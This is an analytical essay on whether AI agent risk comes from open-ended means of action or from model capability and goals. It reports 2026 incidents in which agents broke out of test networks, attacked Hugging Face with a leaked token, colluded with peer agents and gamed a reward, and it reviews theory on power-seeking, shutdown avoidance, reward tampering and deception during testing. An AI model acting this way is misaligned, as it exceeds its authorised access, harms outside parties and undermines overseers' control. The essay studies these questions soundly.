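After the incident, OpenAI measured how much the missing safeguards mattered by testing how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. This is strong evidence that the test conditions contributed a great deal, although the figure comes from OpenAI and applies to one kind of task. Even a reduction that large would not make such events negligible at a large scale. As a rough illustration, a hundredth of 3.5 percent is still 7 agents in every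 20,000.

Misconfiguration is a weaker explanation for the July intrusion than for Anthropic's cases. Anthropic's agents found an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get through a barrier that the company had tested. Hacking exercises also don't explain what happened in May, when agents sought outside access while working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. In another training task, an agent that had to recreate a software package broke into the original through the testing interface, copied it and received a high reward. Impossible or seemingly impossible tasks don't account for every case either, since AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

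A setup error can give an agent access to something, but the agent still has to use it. Such errors are common outside the laboratory. WorkOS had left a predictable login in place, and PocketOS had a token with more authority than the task needed. A script that only renames files would have used neither. The cases therefore show that current agents can find and use access, tools and collaborators that nobody assigned to them, sometimes by defeating a barrier but more often because there was none. The affected companies' own logs record much of this, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the agents were trying to achieve.

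### Were the agents only doing their task?

Early press accounts gave an innocent explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's agents were not explicitly hacking Hugging Face and were just completing a task. It quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an agent kept pursuing its assigned objective after leaving the test environment.

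The reasoning that OpenAI published in August contradicts part of this. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, that this was "arguably unauthorized", and that it still had a solution to find. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. The agents had been told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The attack therefore broke the terms of the task, though its purpose was still to get a passing score.

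Not every agent acted for that purpose, and agents running on the same model behaved in opposite ways on the same message board. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to help others, and one noted that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the swarm. Another hesitated over the harm it might do to Hugging Face, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

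It is uncertain what Anthropic's and AISI's agents took to be real. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Anthropic saw no evidence in these runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, but still considered the lengths Mythos 5 went to a fault that needed further training. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on real people.

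Written reasoning is useful evidence about motive, but investigators can't treat it as a full record of what caused an action. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

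The investigation also had a narrow scope. OpenAI set its dates, which excluded the training runs in May and the later break-in on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI removed some figures to protect commercial information. The Decoder reports that METR has argued such inquiries should establish whether training reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The outside researchers' agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. OpenAI has since found that out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that training then reinforced it.

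## Does the new risk come from the means of action or from the intelligence using them?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had open means of action and a capable model choosing among them, so the incident alone can't show which of the two made them dangerous. Some researchers blame the means, some the intelligence and its goals, and some the combination. Others think that neither is new in kind, or that no computer program can have truly open means of action.

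### Programs that write programs

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face attribute the danger to what people let a system do. They rank systems by how much control the model has over what the program does.

| What the model decides | Their name for the system | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple processor | Everything |
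| Which branch of the program runs | Router | How each function works |
| Which function runs, and with what inputs | Tool call | Which functions are on offer |
| What to do next and whether to continue | Multi-step agent | Which functions exist |
| What new code to write and run | Fully autonomous agent | Nothing |

They conclude that the risk to people rises with each step, and that nobody should develop the last kind of system, which can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Complete freedom to create code could let a system override human control.

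This argument applies even when the model is neither brilliant nor hostile. Mitchell and colleagues describe the effects of an ordinary inaccuracy at different levels of autonomy. A system that calls tools picks the wrong one, a multi-step agent carries the error into later steps, and in a system that writes its own code, nothing limits the result. They drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research to reason about where harm could arise, but did not measure how often it does.

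The table, though, ranks both what a system can do and how closely people supervise it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A coding agent that writes and runs new code is at the top of Mitchell's table, but if its user approves every command, that user is still an approver. Knight Capital's order router, by contrast, had no approver but could take only one kind of action. The same ambiguity affects the term "fully autonomous". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, uses it for systems that work without any oversight, so it can report that none are in operation yet even though coding agents run their own programs every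 day.

Mitchell and colleagues could answer that open-ended means of action weaken supervision even when the supervisor stays in place. A shop manager knows what will happen when approving a single refund, but often doesn't when approving a program. This defends the ranking well, but it makes the danger depend on the supervisor's understanding of the program as well as on the agent's means.

A harder problem for the view is that an incompetent controller can do little with the means it has. A program that typed random characters into a shell would have the same tools as the best coding agent but achieve almost nothing. The weak models that Wang and colleagues tested gained little from being able to write code. If the means were the whole source of the risk, the quality of the model should matter much less than it does.

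Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, offer a version of the argument in which the danger comes from novelty itself. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Let M be the observer's model of the system at time t, and let L measure how badly M predicts a later output A. The system is novel if for every later time t′ there is a still later time t* such that

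E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)]

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet a future output that is harder to predict than the last. The system is learnable if a longer history of outputs improves the observer's predictions. Sheth and colleagues infer that nobody can define such a system's errors in advance, so safety has to be a continuing process of finding and reducing risks. They also expect that developers can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once.

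Sheth and colleagues' definition doesn't fit most of the agents described so far. They class ordinary language-model agents as "traditional" systems because an agent that repairs a program and stops does not produce endless novelty. Novelty also doesn't imply harm. Software that kept drawing stranger pictures forever, and only displayed them, would satisfy the inequality. Unpredictable outputs become dangerous when something executes them, so the risk still depends on the means of action.

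### Planning and power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith attributes the danger to the controller. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems with three properties, and an open action space is not one of them. The systems have *advanced capabilities*, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. They engage in *agentic planning*, making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning this model represents with reasonable accuracy what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

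Carlsmith's reason is that a system that plans, understands power and has the wrong objectives would work against the people trying to contain it. A plane crash or reactor meltdown can do great damage, but the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, spreads and is hard to clean up, though it doesn't resist cleanup. He accepts that systems that don't resist containment could also do a lot of harm, but thinks the power they already have would limit it. MCAS is one such system, since it could not stop pilots from using a switch to cut power to the trim motor.

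Open means of action then seem to be something a capable system obtains. Carlsmith discusses limiting a system's options, for instance by keeping its computer off the internet, and compares this with hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. If the contractor is a better hacker than the employer realises, the precaution has failed without the employer knowing. On this view, a list of permitted actions is reliable only against a controller too weak to get round it. In a small example of this, OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws to leave a network that the company had tested.

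Generality isn't essential to Carlsmith's argument either. He thinks specialised systems would usually be safer, and that a system good at one kind of medical research but not at hacking or persuasion could still help cure cancer. But a system that excelled only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very widely.

### The option-keeping theorem

Carlsmith relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for systems whose actions are fixed and listed from the start.

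Suppose a warehouse robot has only three possible final states. It can let its owner switch it off, or it can stay on and then go to room A or room B, where it remains. A reward function gives each final state a number, and the robot maximises its average reward over a very long time, so the moments spent on the way don't count. Any three different numbers, such as 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the final states in six orders.

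| Reward for off | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four orders out of six. With n rooms instead of two, the share is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 final states is equally likely to have the highest number. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, gives a share of at least three-quarters for a small example of this type, which matches the formula for n = 3. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for the character in the video game Pac-Man.

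The proof for larger problems works by swapping. If switching off is best under some reward function, exchanging the rewards for "off" and "room A" gives room A the higher reward, so staying on becomes best. Every reward function that favours switching off therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, and no two share a partner. The theorem's conclusion is that staying on is optimal for "most" reward functions, which means for at least half of the ways of rearranging the rewards in any given one.

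The swap requires the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after the other. Turner and colleagues define an option by the states it leads to. Let f record how often a course of action visits each state, with later visits counting for less according to a discount rate γ. Its value is f · r, where r lists the rewards. One choice offers more options than another if its set of such records contains the other's set under different labels. They then define the power of a state s as the robot's average ability to do well from there:

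POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best course of action from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the robot's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can still choose between the two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

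A system can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has only four actions and cannot write code, find passwords or build tools, so such reasons don't require an open action space. Openness still has a role in the formula, because the share of reward functions that favour staying on rises with n, from 67 percent with two rooms to 99 percent with 99. By this count, a system that can reach more by staying on has more reason to do so.

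A system may also have a reason to resist shutdown but no means of doing so. Turner and colleagues write that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". An autopilot that can only move an aircraft's elevator cannot disable its own disconnect button, even if it would gain from doing so.

### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The theorem covers optimal behaviour in problems with finitely many states, while trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but haven't proved it. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking takes power from others. Counting reward functions also ignores that designers choose them with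 some care.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents with those goals will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for the first claim doesn't establish the third. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

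He also shows how much the theorem depends on how a modeller defines the states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the robot can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the rest of the warehouse still has two rooms, the highest number falls in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102, so by the same reasoning most robots would go there. If that reasoning is sound, adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for robots that resist being switched off. One could object that a sensible robot would treat all the dream states as much the same, but that means giving up counting states, in which case the count for the original robot also proves little.

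This objection succeeds against the counting argument, but there is another reason for a machine to avoid shutdown. People mostly reward machines for results in the world, such as a delivered parcel, and a machine that is off, or asleep in Dreamland, delivers nothing. This argument is sound for many ordinary tasks and supports Thorstad's first claim, and perhaps a weak form of the second, but it doesn't show how far a machine would go.

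Thorstad thinks language models are reassuring about how far an AI's values might stray from human ones. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He argues more broadly that if a system is fairly good at learning values, it isn't just luck when it has decent ones. A person who helps an old woman across the street could in theory have had the opposite values, in which robbing her is good and helping her is terrible, but that possibility doesn't make such values likely.

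Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding what people want from pursuing it, and the events of 2026 lend some support to that distinction. OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and many joined in anyway, so a model's ability to state the right moral reasons is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. But those agents were mainly trying to get a passing score, so their conduct casts doubt on Thorstad's reassurance but falls far short of establishing his third claim.

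### Three ingredients of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and argues that a system is dangerous only if it has all three. Its account of *reward tampering* illustrates how the three combine. A trainer teaches a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. Once grown, the bear realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and it stops doing tricks. Developers also train AI systems with rewards, which are numbers stored in a computer's memory. A system that could write to that memory would get the highest reward at every step without doing any task, and would then have a reason to prevent anyone from undoing the change.

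To tamper with its reward, a system must have reward as its goal, a model of how that reward is produced, and access to the stored reward values. An autopilot meets none of these conditions. An agent with a shell may meet the last one by accident because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the computer that stores the reward is part of the environment in which the agent acts. They regard full reward tampering as speculative for now, though researchers have observed weak forms of it in artificial test settings.

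If the risk requires goals, intelligence and means of action together, developers can choose which one to remove. Bengio and colleagues prefer to remove the goals, by building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. They also discuss removing part of the intelligence, by training a narrow system that is superhuman in one field and knows little about hacking or persuasion, but they warn that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude. Most current safety measures leave the goals and intelligence in place and try to restrict the means of action. Bengio and colleagues compare this to building a cage around a cub when nobody has ever seen an adult of the species.

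Affordances, goals and intelligence affect one another, so it is misleading to treat risk as roughly their product, which would be zero if any of them were zero. Intelligence can produce new affordances, as in the case of Carlsmith's contractor, and acting can produce intelligence. Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence develop together because every action tests a system's predictions. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. A developer who sets one of these factors low therefore can't assume that it will stay low.

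Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals and its generality. They profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and a Waymo car. None of the four dimensions measures whether an agent's possible actions are open-ended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that philosophers sometimes connect autonomy with the range of actions open to an agent, but they define it as acting without outside direction. Efficacy comes closer, but a system can have great effects through a few actuators. A Waymo car, for example, can kill someone with a steering motor and an accelerator. Their framework would place a driverless car and a coding agent far apart on generality, but it would not record that engineers can list the car's actions but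 not the coding agent's.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also treats risk as coming from both the model and its means of action. It tells developers to look for sources of serious risk in a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances, which include access to tools and the degree of human oversight. Two developers that sell the same model, one with a shell and one without, would therefore have to assess different risks.

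The main weakness of a framework with three or four dimensions is that it can explain almost any incident after it has happened. AlphaZero plans very well and has a clear goal, but it isn't dangerous. Bengio's division attributes this to its affordances, which are the legal moves of a board game. Carlsmith would say that it has no strategic awareness, since its model of the world contains only the board. Both explanations fit. The joint view is useful only if it predicts that the ingredients interact, so that giving a shell to a capable, goal-directed model raises the risk much more than giving the same shell to a weak one.

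### Ordinary precautions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that AI needs a new theory of danger. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans owe their power much more to technology than to their brains. People routinely restrict power, though nobody knows how to cap a system's intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, and access controls that give each program only the permissions its task requires.

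They agree with Mitchell and colleagues that what matters is what a system can do to the world, but disagree about whether this creates a new problem for engineers. They also expect businesses to hand over power gradually, so a system that misread its instructions badly enough to wreck a factory would show the fault in less important work first, and its owner wouldn't give it more power.

The record so far partly supports this view. Standard security advice covers the mistakes that exposed WorkOS and PocketOS. But Knight Capital suffered its losses even though a federal rule already required the automatic limits that would have stopped its router. Ordinary precautions help only if people use them, and competition gives companies a reason to remove restrictions that slow an agent down.

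Carlsmith raises a deeper objection. The gradual handover works if good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones, but a system with strategic awareness might behave well during testing because it expects more power afterwards, and it might recognise the difference between a test and real use. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem that researchers can solve in the usual way. They may be right, but this is a forecast about research, and the history of electricity can't make it certain.

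In *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, Eric Drexler proposes an *open agency*, an arrangement meant to keep even very capable systems within bounds. Several models propose plans, other models criticise them, people choose, and separate agents carry out each step within a schedule and a budget. To build a factory, for example, one system might draft designs, another check their cost, and a third order only the steel. Drexler criticises the habit of imagining one dominant agent that makes plans in secret and carries them out. Any role in an open agency could go to an arbitrarily capable model, because he relies on dividing the roles rather than on the systems being weak.

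A budget and a deadline limit how much an agent can spend and how long it can run, but not what it can do in that time. PocketOS lost its database within seconds, and the OpenAI agent that first tried to compromise the software store was doing a tightly bounded task, filling in a spreadsheet. An agent's means therefore need to be bounded as well as its task. Drexler's scheme also relies on independent critics, but agents have shown a tendency to help their peers. He concedes that dangerous agents may emerge anyway, and that preventing them from achieving catastrophic goals may require a level of human cooperation that is hard to get. This puts him closer to Bengio than the contrast between agents and agencies suggests.

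### Can a program have open means at all?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reject the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that an AI agent could find uses for things that nobody foresaw. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they argue that living things can discover new affordances but algorithms can't, and that this fundamentally limits artificial general intelligence.

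Their argument starts from everyday objects. Kauffman has pointed out that an engine block, besides being part of an engine, can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. The number of uses is indefinite, because each depends on what other objects and purposes are around. The uses have no natural order, so no procedure can step from one to the next. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since being a good paperweight doesn't imply being able to crack coconuts. They argue that an algorithm can only recombine symbols and operations that its designers fixed beforehand, so it can never arrive at a use that these don't already represent. An organism has to keep itself alive, so its surroundings matter to it, and it can take up a new use without deriving it.

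The argument is convincing about deduction, but an agent can instead try something and look at the result. In the late 1980s, Peter Cariani, a theorist of adaptive systems, distinguished between two kinds of device. Some have fixed sensors and effectors (his word for actuators) and adapt only the computation between them. Others build new sensors or effectors, which changes what they can detect or do. His favourite example of the second kind was a machine that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Conducting threads grew in a metal salt solution as Pask passed current through it, and he favoured threads that responded to sound. The device started without a sensor for sound but came to distinguish between two tones.

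Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger case in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). Their circuit board had a set of transistors connected by programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches, kept the better-scoring circuits and varied them. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, so the score rewarded a suitable output signal. Some of the winning circuits instead worked as radio receivers, producing the signal by picking up and amplifying waves from nearby computers. The conducting tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although the experimenters had given the algorithm neither an aerial nor any information about radio waves.

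The algorithm's outputs could all be listed, since a board with k two-position switches has exactly 2ᵏ settings. But nobody could have told from the list that a setting would work as a radio, because that depended on the physics of the board and on what happened to be switched on in the same room. A fixed set of outputs can have open-ended effects once it is connected to the physical world. Bird and Layzell pointed out that a simulation would not have produced the receiver unless its programmer had thought to include radio waves.

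Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can answer that the algorithm only followed a score that people had set, the new use came from physics, and people recognised the circuit as a radio. Cariani would accept part of this, since he too held that pure computation can't create new sensors or effectors. But his distinction puts the boundary between a program confined to a formal world and a program connected to something it can alter, whereas Roli and colleagues put it between algorithms and organisms. A coding agent with an internet connection is plainly on the connected side.

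The thesis that an artificial agent can only recombine known uses of things might be true and still make little difference to safety. Stolen passwords, rented computers and false identities are all well documented in the human writing used to train models. An agent limited to known uses would still have more combinations available than any engineer can check. The thesis would matter more for distant predictions about machines that invent new technologies without human help.

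### What each answer predicts

The five positions can sound like differences of emphasis, but they lead to different expectations.

| Source of the risk | What should happen if this is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Means of action | A careless, mediocre model with a shell is dangerous, and a brilliant one with six fixed tools is not | Models given identical means differ greatly in the harm they do |
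| Intelligence and goals | A capable enough model gets round any short menu, and a model with sound goals is safe even with a shell | Restricting the tools of very capable models keeps working |
| Both together | Taking away any one ingredient removes most of the risk | One ingredient alone causes comparable harm |
| Nothing new in kind | Ordinary security keeps serious harm in check as models improve | Well-secured systems fail more often as models improve |
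| Programs lack truly open means | Every new trick turns out to recombine uses that people had already recorded | An agent finds a use with no precedent in its training or instructions |

Two results from the 2026 tests are relevant to the first three rows. AISI gave seven models the same challenge and the same internet connection, and agents running on Mythos 5 acted against outsiders far more often than the rest. The means were equal, so something about the models made the difference, which is hard to explain by the means alone. OpenAI did roughly the reverse, keeping the same model and changing its surroundings. Those changes could make attacks on infrastructure far rarer, which the model's intelligence alone doesn't easily explain.

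Both results fit the joint view better than its rivals, although neither experiment isolated a single factor. OpenAI changed the system prompt along with the harness, and a prompt can change what a model tries to do as well as what it can do. AISI's models differed in both capability and propensity, so the comparison can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of goals. A better test would run weak and strong models with narrow tools and with open tools, using the same solvable tasks and instructions throughout. The joint view predicts that a strong model with open tools would do far more harm than the separate effects would suggest.

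No single experiment could settle whether this is a new kind of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is about how well precautions keep pace over years, and the evidence for it has to come from comparing AI agents with machines that people have already learned to control.

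## What can the record of earlier machines tell us about agents?

If AI agents are dangerous because they combine open-ended means of action with general ability, then machines with only one of these features should have done much less harm. Some such machines have long records.

| | Simple rules | Learned ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed means of action | Autopilot, Knight Capital's order router | Driverless car |
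| Open means of action | Morris worm, NotPetya | Coding agent with a shell |

An autopilot and a coding agent differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Computer worms and driverless cars come closer to isolating one difference, though neither does so completely. A worm can take over new machines but can't write new programs, and a driverless car has learned to drive but little else.

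### Worms

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other computers. The Morris worm, named after its author, Robert Morris, then a graduate student, was released onto the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. It spread to thousands of machines and disrupted them for days. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) used decompiled copies to work out how it operated.

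Each copy searched its host's files for the names of other machines, then tried to enter them by three routes. The first used the trust administrators had set up between machines, which let a user of one run commands on another. The second sent a 536-byte message to a program that looked up users. The message was too long for the memory set aside for it, and the machine ran part of it as code. The third used a debugging option that made the mail program accept commands where it should have accepted only an address.

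Between these attempts, the worm guessed passwords. It first tried a blank password, the account name forwards and backwards, and the user's names. Where users were careless, these guesses could work for up to 30 percent of passwords. It then tried a built-in list of 432 words, followed by the machine's own dictionary. Because people often used the same password on several machines, one correct guess could give the worm access to more than one.

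The worm therefore broke into computers and found passwords that its author could not have listed, but it couldn't devise a new way to break in. It ran on only two types of computer, the Sun 3 and the VAX, and the overlong message worked only on the VAX. If every method failed on a computer, the worm marked that computer as immune and moved on. After 12 hours it erased those marks and could then try the same methods on the same computers again.

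This made the worm easy to stop. To enter a machine, it had to compile a small program there, and it ran the compiler by its usual name. By 5 a.m. the next day, programmers at Berkeley had circulated defences that included renaming the compiler. A capable coding agent would probably look for the compiler under another name or install a new one. By about 7 p.m., roughly 25 hours after release, the Berkeley group had posted patches for all the flaws the worm used.

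Most of the disruption came from the number of copies of the worm. When two copies met on one machine, one was supposed to stop, but it did so only after a long delay, and one copy in seven never checked for others. Machines slowed down as copies accumulated, and some failed completely. As with MCAS and Knight Capital, the harm came from repetition. Spafford found that the worm did not destroy files or send users' data anywhere.

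NotPetya was far more destructive. It spread in June 2017 through an update to MeDoc, tax accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, according to *NotPetya (2017)* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit. Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom have attributed the attack to Russia. The program entered Windows machines through a flaw in their file-sharing system. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others on the same network, so it could reach computers whose owners had already fixed the flaw. It then encrypted the infected machines' hard drives.

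About 80 percent of the systems NotPetya affected were in Ukraine, but it also hit companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the courier FedEx. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion, though this figure is rough. Six of the largest corporate victims lost a total of about $2.3 billion, and the White House's public statement, quoted in ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* (2018), mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage".

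NotPetya counts against the simplest version of the joint view, because a program with open means and no ability to learn did more damage than any of the agent incidents of 2026. But the attack still needed human intelligence to find the flaw in Windows, choose the accounting software and write the program. People did this work in advance, and the program couldn't revise it once defenders reacted.

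An agent can keep looking for methods during an attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, found a way onto the internet less than three weeks after their first attempt failed. The comparison with earlier machines suggests that general ability may matter more after defenders respond than in the first hours of an attack.

General ability also makes an attack harder to describe. Within four weeks of the Morris worm's release, Spafford had published an account of every significant routine in it, from which defenders could learn everything the worm could do. Nobody can produce such an account of a language model from its parameters.

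### Driverless cars

A driverless car's controller includes neural networks trained on driving data. It controls steering, acceleration and braking, but it can't acquire other ways to act. If learned control were dangerous by itself, these cars should have a poor safety record.

The best evidence concerns Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis. Its latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January 2025. The study compares the cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. They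 did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

Waymo's own more recent figures cover 270 million miles up to June 2026 and show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company puts the reduction at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,025.

Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

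In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent check called *Rise of the machines*. The researchers read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless-car companies also report minor bumps, and the study classed only 22 percent of crashes involving highly automated vehicles as reportable or possibly reportable. By that standard, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81 percent lower.

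The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes several weaknesses in the IIHS study. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often travel empty, so its injury rate would be lower even if its driving were no safer. The researchers warned that reading crash descriptions by hand won't work as fleets grow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

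The results also vary by place. The study used about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and Benzinga (2026) gives the figures for each city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, on a small sample |

There is strong evidence that a learned controller can drive more safely than people when there are limits on where it goes and what it can do, even though engineers can't trace its decisions to written requirements. That evidence doesn't show that every fault is rare. For example, Waymo has a low crash rate, but its school-bus fault still led to a recall.

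The record also provides little evidence about general ability. A network trained to drive has learned nothing about passwords or bank accounts, so it probably couldn't do anything useful with a shell. Carlsmith, who attributes the danger to planning and strategic awareness, would also expect such a system to be safe. Testing his view requires a system with broad knowledge but few ways to act, and the closest available is a language model that can only chat.

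### A model that can only write messages

AISI and the University of Oxford tested how much such a model can achieve by conversation alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

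Except for the random members of the public, the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
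| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. Coaching the human debaters with the AI model that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

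The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the model by about 21 pence. The model needed no tools to do this, because the participants gave the money themselves.

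This weakens the view that a model is harmless until someone connects it to software. A model with only a chat window could still get money transferred or obtain a password by persuading someone who has access to them. This also makes it hard to find a general system that fits the fixed-means corner of the table, because such a system normally produces language, and people can act on language in more ways than anyone can list.

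When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. Persuading a bank employee to approve a fraudulent payment would be a different task, so these results can't be used to estimate how often it would work.

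The models also didn't have to find anyone to persuade, because the researchers had recruited an audience for them. To reach people on its own, a model needs accounts, contact details and a way to send messages, all of which are means of action. The agent that pressed a software maintainer in AISI's network tests had them, but a model confined to a private chat lacks them.

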